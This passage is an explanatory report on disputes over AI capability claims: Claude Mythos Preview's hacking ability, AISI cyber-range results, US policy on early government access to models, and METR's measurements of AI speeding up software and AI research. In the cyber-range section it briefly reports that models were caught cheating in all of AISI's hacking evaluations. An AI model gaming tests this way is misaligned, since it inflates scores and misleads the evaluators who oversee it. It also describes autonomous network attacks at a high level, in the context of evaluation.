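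Anthropic's figure of "thousands" of serious flaws relied partly on the model's own severity ratings. Hired experts had reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89 percent of cases. But Anthropic sent the most severe reports for review first, so those 198 may not be typical of the rest.

Anthropic gave the model to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The researchers expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding flaws had. They feared attackers would benefit more in the short run, and wanted defenders to start repairing critical software before similar models became widely available.

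### Small models, a rival and one flaw in curl

The writer Cal Newport brought the doubts to a wide audience in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with more than 500 zero-days. He thought Mythos Preview's score of 83.1 percent on a well-known benchmark, against 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, showed solid progress but no alarming leap. He also cited an experiment by AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find software flaws. Anthropic had presented a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system as an example of what Mythos Preview could do. AISLE tested eight small, publicly downloadable models on the same flaw, and all eight identified it.

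A reader commented on Newport's article that AISLE had made the task much easier by giving the small models the code that contained the flaw, often with hints about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started from the whole project. Much of the work in finding a flaw is deciding where to look among thousands of files. AISLE had acknowledged in its report that its results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

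AISLE replied that a well-designed program can narrow the search before it calls on a small model. This is plausible, and if true, attackers could do without the best models. But the experiment did not test that step or require the small models to build a working exploit. When the security company Semgrep gave older models the right files without hints, none found either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw.

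Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe had followed. On AISI's hardest hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today. AISI had earlier reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview. The 2.8-point gap between the models was smaller than the gap of about 4.4 points between the two Mythos Preview results, so the comparison gave no reason to rank either model first.

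The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited software in the world, tried Mythos Preview on their code. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he had used before.

Those earlier tools had probably removed most of the flaws an AI could find, which makes curl a hard test. But AISLE says its own system later found six more in the repaired code, so Mythos Preview had missed some. Still, this was one scan of one unusually clean project, and other users had very different results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers.

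### Epoch AI's division of the question

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and reached a separate conclusion for each ability. To assess exploit building, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months earlier than the trend predicted (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months earlier (1 to 5 months).

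Epoch called this a major advance, and the evidence supports that, although its size is uncertain. Much of the lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic designed and ran one of them, and the other three came from outside the company.

Epoch could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 average in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The 1990 gene therapy trial was similarly hard to interpret because the girls were also taking an enzyme drug.

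An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving an old and a new model the same budget and code. Epoch found no suitable benchmark, because models already scored near the maximum on existing tests of this skill. Epoch judged that the practical gain was probably in report quality. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. This saves maintainers a lot of effort, because they have to check each report by hand.

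### Two versions and full benchmarks

In much of the public argument, people were unknowingly discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let some testers use an early version, then gave Project Glasswing a considerably stronger one. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking tasks, so people who said the two models were equal were often right about the version they had seen. Those who said Mythos Preview was far ahead were right about the later version, which was the one that mattered to defenders.

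Benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum also obscured the difference. On CyberGym, the benchmark behind Newport's comparison, Epoch estimated that about 5 percent of the tasks were described too vaguely to solve reliably. Excluding those, Opus 4.6 failed about 28 percent of all tasks and Mythos Preview about 12 percent. The 16-point gain therefore eliminated more than half of the avoidable failures.

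ExploitBench and ExploitGym, benchmarks released after the first comparisons, could measure higher levels of ability and showed a much wider gap between Claude Mythos Preview and other models. Supporters of Anthropic's account had been citing earlier scores that could not show how far ahead the model was, while sceptics had treated the same scores as proof that it was not ahead at all.

### The British cyber ranges

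AISI published the first independent results on 13 April. Besides short exercises, it used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network and takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered the early version, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added the newer one in May.

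| Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | Full completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None, 16 steps on average | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10, 22 steps on average | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better on The Last Ones by chance almost one time in five. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no other model had done, so chance is a less likely explanation.

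The early version failed on Cooling Tower, which represents a network that controls industrial equipment, and its failure shows how easily a negative result can be misread. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* said the model had failed completely in industrial environments. AISI had explained that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. As with other AI tests, the result was only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the newer version soon passed.

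The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were also easier to attack than many real networks, because they had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but that it was unknown whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers miss it.

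### The December result

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The designers followed many good defensive practices and did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

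Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Twelve successes in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance if its true success rate were below 78 percent.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. An alert team might have stopped some of the attacks. But this network had no planted route, which removes the main reason to dismiss the earlier ranges, that models only had to find a weakness the testers had put there.

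OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level. AISI considers that the December results support the rating for both models. Uncertainty about hacking ability had justified precautions, and within months that ability had been measured. This has not happened with biological weapons.

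The result shows that the sceptics' broader expectation of steady, manageable progress was wrong, but not that Mythos Preview had this ability in April, because AISI did not test it on Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers were slower to use the new abilities than the tests might suggest. By September 2026 software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models,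 or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers, and exploited familiar mistakes faster and more persistently.

So far, the harm has come mostly from ordinary models, as some sceptics predicted. Anthropic may still have been right to withhold the stronger one. Few people could use it, so the absence of attacks with it is no evidence of what would have happened if everyone could.

Withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities, but nobody knows for how long. AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up between August and November 2026. But AISI warned against this inference because the recent jumps in ability might be harder to copy.

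### Warnings to banks in April 2026

American officials acted without waiting for any of these tests. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement and six days before AISI's first report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met in Washington with the heads of five of the largest US banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos Preview and similar models and to take precautions. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders the same week.

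Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned at an event in New York that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open" and said regulators had to work out how far it could really find and exploit flaws. A group of major financial institutions and the Bank of England, which the Bank convenes, discussed the model on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group includes the firms whose defences were in question, so its statement is weaker evidence than an outside test would have been.

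A warning was a sensible response to a claim that nobody had checked. Acting on it would do the banks little harm even if Anthropic was exaggerating, because patching old software is worthwhile anyway. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model had shown that "a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed". Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley could also try the model themselves, as they had access through Anthropic.

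*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, criticizes the Washington meeting for producing no rules, written record or public statement. If one of those banks later suffers a serious attack, a court may have to decide whether its directors ignored a warning, without knowing what the warning was. The article proposes that officials give attendees a confidential written summary. Agencies may prefer to avoid records that a court could order them to hand over, but without a summary each bank's lawyers have to reconstruct the meeting from memory.

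The British government also began using the models itself. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes work by the NCSC and the technology ministry on using them to defend public bodies.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's administration had generally opposed AI regulation, but the hacking results changed its approach. An early draft of an executive order asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The White House dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation. The order Trump signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

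Participation is voluntary, and agencies may not turn the scheme into a licensing requirement. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the government cannot veto a release and companies decide when to launch. The government may choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get early access as well. A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury lets officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators share what they learn about software flaws.

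Agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American government networks, then decides which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover. Basing coverage on what a model can do avoids the weakness of a computation threshold.

There was good reason to want a new test. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks and called the benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells such agents, but Epoch had also found that AI scores on several of the tests were close to the maximum.

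Thirty days is enough time to run a benchmark and warn the most likely targets, but far too little to repair the flaws. Anthropic gives software makers up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, and it says that almost none of the flaws found in the first month of searching had a patch when it announced the model. For dangerous models, the useful delay is therefore one that the company imposes on itself, as Anthropic did.

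A voluntary scheme can also fail because too few companies take part, as the nanomaterial reporting schemes did, but this one needs only a handful. The bigger developers have reasons to cooperate. They want good relations with a government that buys their products, and a company that refused would have to justify its decision if its model were later used in an attack.

### The secret framework and the records request

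The administration finished the detailed rules by 1 August but did not publish them. An article on the AI Now Institute's website reported that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would see the contents. The institute is a research group critical of the industry. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public may never see a score, because the benchmark is classified and the companies share their models in confidence.

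On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the complete text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). On 1 September, it announced a lawsuit against the White House cyber office and three other bodies, arguing that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The order itself leaves that decision to the developer, but without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how much pressure the scheme puts on companies in practice. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the group's suspicion that secrecy could hide favouritism or corruption, but no evidence of either has come to light.

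In September the government released 132 pages, which disclosed very little according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The group then agreed to narrow its request to the text of the framework, the terms that companies accept, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. The White House cyber office still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office's letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and internal deliberations.

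### Secrecy and the need to check a disputed measurement

Officials have sound reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A collection of realistic attacks could help criminals, and public tasks could contaminate the training data of the next models. Companies may also share an unreleased model more readily if nobody will publish its weaknesses.

Outsiders could make sense of the dispute over Mythos Preview's hacking ability only because testers had published their methods. AISI stated that its first results came from an earlier version of the model, gave the number of attempts and the token limit, and described what its ranges left out. Epoch could then see that people had been comparing different versions, and that scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum. If the NSA secretly tested an early version of a model and judged that the scheme did not cover it, nobody outside the government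 and the company could notice that the released version was stronger.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence is possible. That applies to companies as well as governments, including to Anthropic's claims of 7 April. However, anyone who could run a rival model on the same code could challenge Anthropic's claims, whereas outsiders cannot rerun a classified benchmark.

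Much of what outsiders need to know could be published without revealing how an attack works. The NSA could report which version of a model it tested, how many attempts it made, how many tokens it allowed, whether safeguards were on and how close the best models came to the maximum score. It could also publish fingerprints, as Anthropic has, so that readers could later confirm that nobody changed the tasks or the pass mark after seeing a result. AISI already publishes most of these details about its ranges without revealing how the models broke in.

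Such details would not expose faulty tasks. Epoch found the faulty tasks in its own mathematics benchmark only by rechecking the problems themselves. Some independent researchers would therefore need security clearance to inspect the benchmark, and permission to say publicly whether it was sound.

There is less reason to withhold the framework than the tasks. Publishing the names of the trusted partners and the scheme's legal basis would not help anyone break into a computer. Some of the criteria might, if they described particular weaknesses, but the government could remove those passages and release the rest. Researchers who might find a mistake in the rules currently cannot read them, although the companies whose models are assessed can.

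## AI speeding up software and AI research: measured gains against reported gains

It is harder to tell whether AI makes people work faster than whether it can take over a network in a hacking test, because nobody can observe how long the same job would have taken without AI. Workers' own estimates can be badly wrong. METR, whose account of biology trials appears above, has tried to measure the effect since 2025, first on ordinary programmers and then on the staff of an AI company.

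### The 2025 trial with open-source developers

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on large projects they already knew well. Each developer listed real tasks in advance, such as fixing a bug, and METR randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took.

METR randomised tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked under both conditions and a fast programmer could not skew the comparison by ending up in one group. This made a small trial more informative, as comparing cells from the same patient did in gene therapy.

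Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. On a task that would have taken two hours without AI, a developer would have believed that the tools saved 24 minutes when they had added about 23.

Critics noted that the sample of 16 people was small and that fewer than half had used the trial's main AI code editor before. AI also offers less help to someone who knows a project well than to a newcomer. These are good reasons not to apply the 19 percent figure to other programmers or to later tools. They explain much less of the gap between the effect participants believed AI had and the effect the trial measured, because both came from the same people doing the same tasks.

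Checking and repairing the AI's work is one likely cause of the lost time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that when AI attempted tasks from the trial, its code often passed automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February 2026 but warned that they were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

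| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than the table suggests, because the people and tasks that would gain most were missing from the data. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

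For example, suppose AI saves a developer 10 percent of the time on 60 tasks and 80 percent on another 40, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 38 percent, but METR would measure only 10 percent if the developer kept the 40 tasks out of the trial.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

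The spread of AI made its effect harder to measure, since a controlled trial needs people who will work without it. Collingridge's dilemma assumes the opposite, that a technology's effects become easier to see as it spreads. The returning developers' results are consistent with a real change since early 2025, but METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of that change.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design solves the recruitment problem, but it doesn't measure how much faster either model is than working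 without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of task AI does best.

Surveys are a cheaper way to estimate these gains. METR (2026) asked respondents separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced, because people may finish extra tasks of little value. METR considers surveys a flawed complement to other evidence because people struggle to estimate these quantities, as its first trial had shown.

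### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure avoids the problem by testing models on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

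p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model may finish a 10-hour task in far less than 10 hours, so the horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the model runs.

For years the horizon doubled about every seven months, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

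An AI with a 27-hour horizon would save less than 27 hours for a programmer who knows the project, because that person would finish the same task sooner than the people METR timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that those people had little prior knowledge of each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program marks the answers. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work, as an employer would.

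Half the attempts at a task of that length also fail, and someone has to identify the failures. The horizon depends heavily on the reliability cut-off. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of just under 7 hours at 80 percent.

The human times are uncertain too. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The exact length of the horizon is therefore uncertain, but a large error would not undo an increase from one hour to more than twenty.

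Models are weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer whose job includes deciding what is worth building will therefore gain less than METR's time horizon suggests.

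Faster coding speeds up only part of a programmer's job. Suppose a programmer spends half of a ten-hour project writing code and half on meetings, design and review. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 hours, and output per hour rises by about 1.8 times. No improvement in coding alone could more than double output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses the same kind of limit to analyse claims about Anthropic's own staff, and notes that some colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

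### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster AI research matters more to regulators than faster programming in general, because better models could speed up work on their successors. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company let METR look at the evidence.

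Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time workers, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had some restrictions.

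METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, reports that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

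Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down, which nobody can check directly. Scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, which would tend to hide progress, so this flaw probably makes the estimate too low.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

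### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot fully follow METR's reasoning to these conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could show rivals how to do the same.

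METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they know about the government's classified hacking benchmark. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

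Because of the redactions, only people with access can settle some of the disagreements. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested that Anthropic had simply caught up with OpenAI. The pace of progress across the industry nearly doubled in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI dates that change to about April. The blogger attributes it almost entirely to OpenAI and sees one similar doubling at Anthropic in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted the same training method later, its jump could be explained without AI coding assistants.

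One of METR's figures fits this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the lower figure would be more accurate if Anthropic had been trailing in 2025. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of that pace to AI.

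Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI caused some of the acceleration, but less than half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more computers. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so quadrupling research labour alone would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling computation as well would make it four times as fast. METR excluded faster growth in computation for training, which is separate from computation for experiments.

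This model also shows why researchers may report far larger gains than the benchmarks do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold to double overall progress, because they still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times. This is only mild support, since developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

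### The August report and a threshold based on expectation

These estimates have practical consequences under Anthropic's own policy. As it does for biological weapons, the policy sets a threshold at which the company has to respond, in this case "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

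Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

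METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The criticism is therefore about whether the company gave the warning in time.

METR (2026) also reviewed the same section of Anthropic's earlier report, from February, and judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion, though it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

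Anthropic changed its position quickly in November. In its filing for a stock market listing, it first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The wording matters because METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, was so close to the threshold that different rules would lead to different conclusions.

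| Rule for deciding that progress has doubled | Result with METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| The whole interval must be above 2 | Not met |
| The central estimate must be at least 2 | Just missed |
| Nobody can rule out a doubling | Met |
| The company expects a doubling | Depends on its forecast |

Anthropic's policy requires only that the company expect a doubling, so a sceptic cannot hold up the response by showing that the measurements are inconclusive. If the policy required observed results, Anthropic could have argued for months over which baseline to use and whether a 1.9-fold acceleration counted as a doubling. The rule is still harder to trigger than the one the company used for biological weapons in 2025, because Anthropic must believe that the acceleration is happening or coming. In the biological weapons case, it had to act because it could not rule out a danger.

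Acting on a forecast makes sense when each gain in AI progress might speed up the next. If the acceleration was a one-time jump, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If gains compound, it will bring four to five years' worth, according to Globaia's account of a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A company that waited for clear proof of compounding would have much less time to prepare for it.

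But the company also makes the forecast itself. Anthropic has the data on which to base an expectation, and nobody outside can tell when it should have formed one. An outsider who suspects that a company has crossed such a threshold must argue without the evidence, while the company can say it has not yet done so without publishing any. METR could challenge the August report only because Anthropic had let it read the private version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore wants Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

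### Why national figures look so different

Economists who look for AI's effects in national statistics find much smaller gains. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains in the United States "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised the country's GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of that increase comes from spending on AI, which would raise GDP even if AI had not made anyone more productive.

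Furman's judgement is compatible with large gains on particular tasks. If programmers account for 2 percent of a country's labour costs and AI halves the time they need for all their work, the country saves 1 percent of its labour costs. If only half the programmers use AI that well, and the change takes two years, the gain is about 0.25 percent a year, too small to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity growth. The saving is smaller still if AI speeds up only the coding part of their job.

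METR's assessment of Anthropic covers an even smaller group, the research staff of one company, and measures how quickly their models improve on benchmarks. Such an improvement would appear in national statistics only after other businesses had bought the better models and reorganised their work around them. Weak productivity figures are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI has already transformed the economy, but they are weak evidence of how fast the next models will arrive.

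## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, officials had to decide before anyone knew how large the effect was. The table compares the disputes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Disputed effect | Source of the doubt | Who held the data | What officials did before it was settled | Where the dispute stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gene therapy | Whether added genes made patients better | Few controls, and patients stayed on other treatment | The investigators, who reported part of it to NIH | Reviewed trials in public and kept funding them | Large benefit in some immune diseases, with a leukaemia risk from older vectors |
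| Carbon nanotubes | Whether they poison cells | Nanotubes soaked up the dye in a standard test | Any laboratory could test samples, but firms knew what they sold | Invited voluntary reports, recommended workplace limits and ruled on single products | Some long, stiff types cause tumours in animals, and evidence in people is inadequate |
| tDCS | Whether it relieves depression or sharpens thinking | Small effects, varied methods and patients who guessed their treatment | Trial teams and device companies | The US approved one depression headset, and the EU put non-medical devices in its highest risk class | Small average benefit in some depression trials, little evidence for healthy users |
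| AI benchmark gains | Whether higher scores mean real ability | Marking rules, faulty questions and leaks | Test makers and developers | The EU set a compute threshold | Gains are real on well-defined tasks, but reliability lags |
| AI and biological weapons | Whether models help novices | Written tests leave out laboratory work | Developers, AISI and trial teams | Mostly left the thresholds to companies | Open |
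| Claude Mythos Preview | Whether its hacking ability was a leap | Secret flaws, two versions and tests near their maximum | Anthropic, its partners and AISI | Warned banks and set up a voluntary access scheme | Major advance in writing exploits, unclear in finding flaws |
| AI speeding up research | How much faster work goes | Nobody sees the same job done without AI | Anthropic, with partial access for METR | Left the threshold to the company | About twofold by METR's estimate, cause disputed |

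People argued over these seven cases for months or years, so the set excludes technologies whose effects were obvious at once. The cases can suggest patterns but can't show how common those patterns are.

Open data did not always end an argument. Anyone can read the detailed results of the depression trials, yet the dispute continues because the measured benefit is small. There was little to dispute in AISI's hacking test, even though hardly anyone could repeat it in December, because the model took over the network in every completed run.

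### Splitting the question

Researchers never settled whether nanotubes in general are toxic. They instead asked narrower questions about length, stiffness and dose, which they could answer. A Greenpeace campaigner quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017) regretted that campaigners had worried so much about the technology as a whole instead of working out which risks were real. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said.

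Epoch AI made progress on Mythos Preview in the same way, by separating finding flaws from exploiting them. The argument over biological weapons is moving in this direction too. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) separates computer-based tests, on which leading models have beaten experts, from controlled laboratory studies, which still find that hands-on skill is a substantial barrier. The sceptics' conclusion is therefore out of date on what models know, but not yet on what novices can do with that knowledge.

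Gene therapy for ADA deficiency is the counterexample, because the broad claim turned out to be right once researchers changed the treatment enough to make its effect too large to miss.

Separating a technology's effects by type or condition can also become a way to excuse failed results, as when supporters of tDCS blame the conditions of each failed experiment. The distinction between long and short nanotubes deserves more trust because it came from earlier work on asbestos and predicted which animals would develop tumours.

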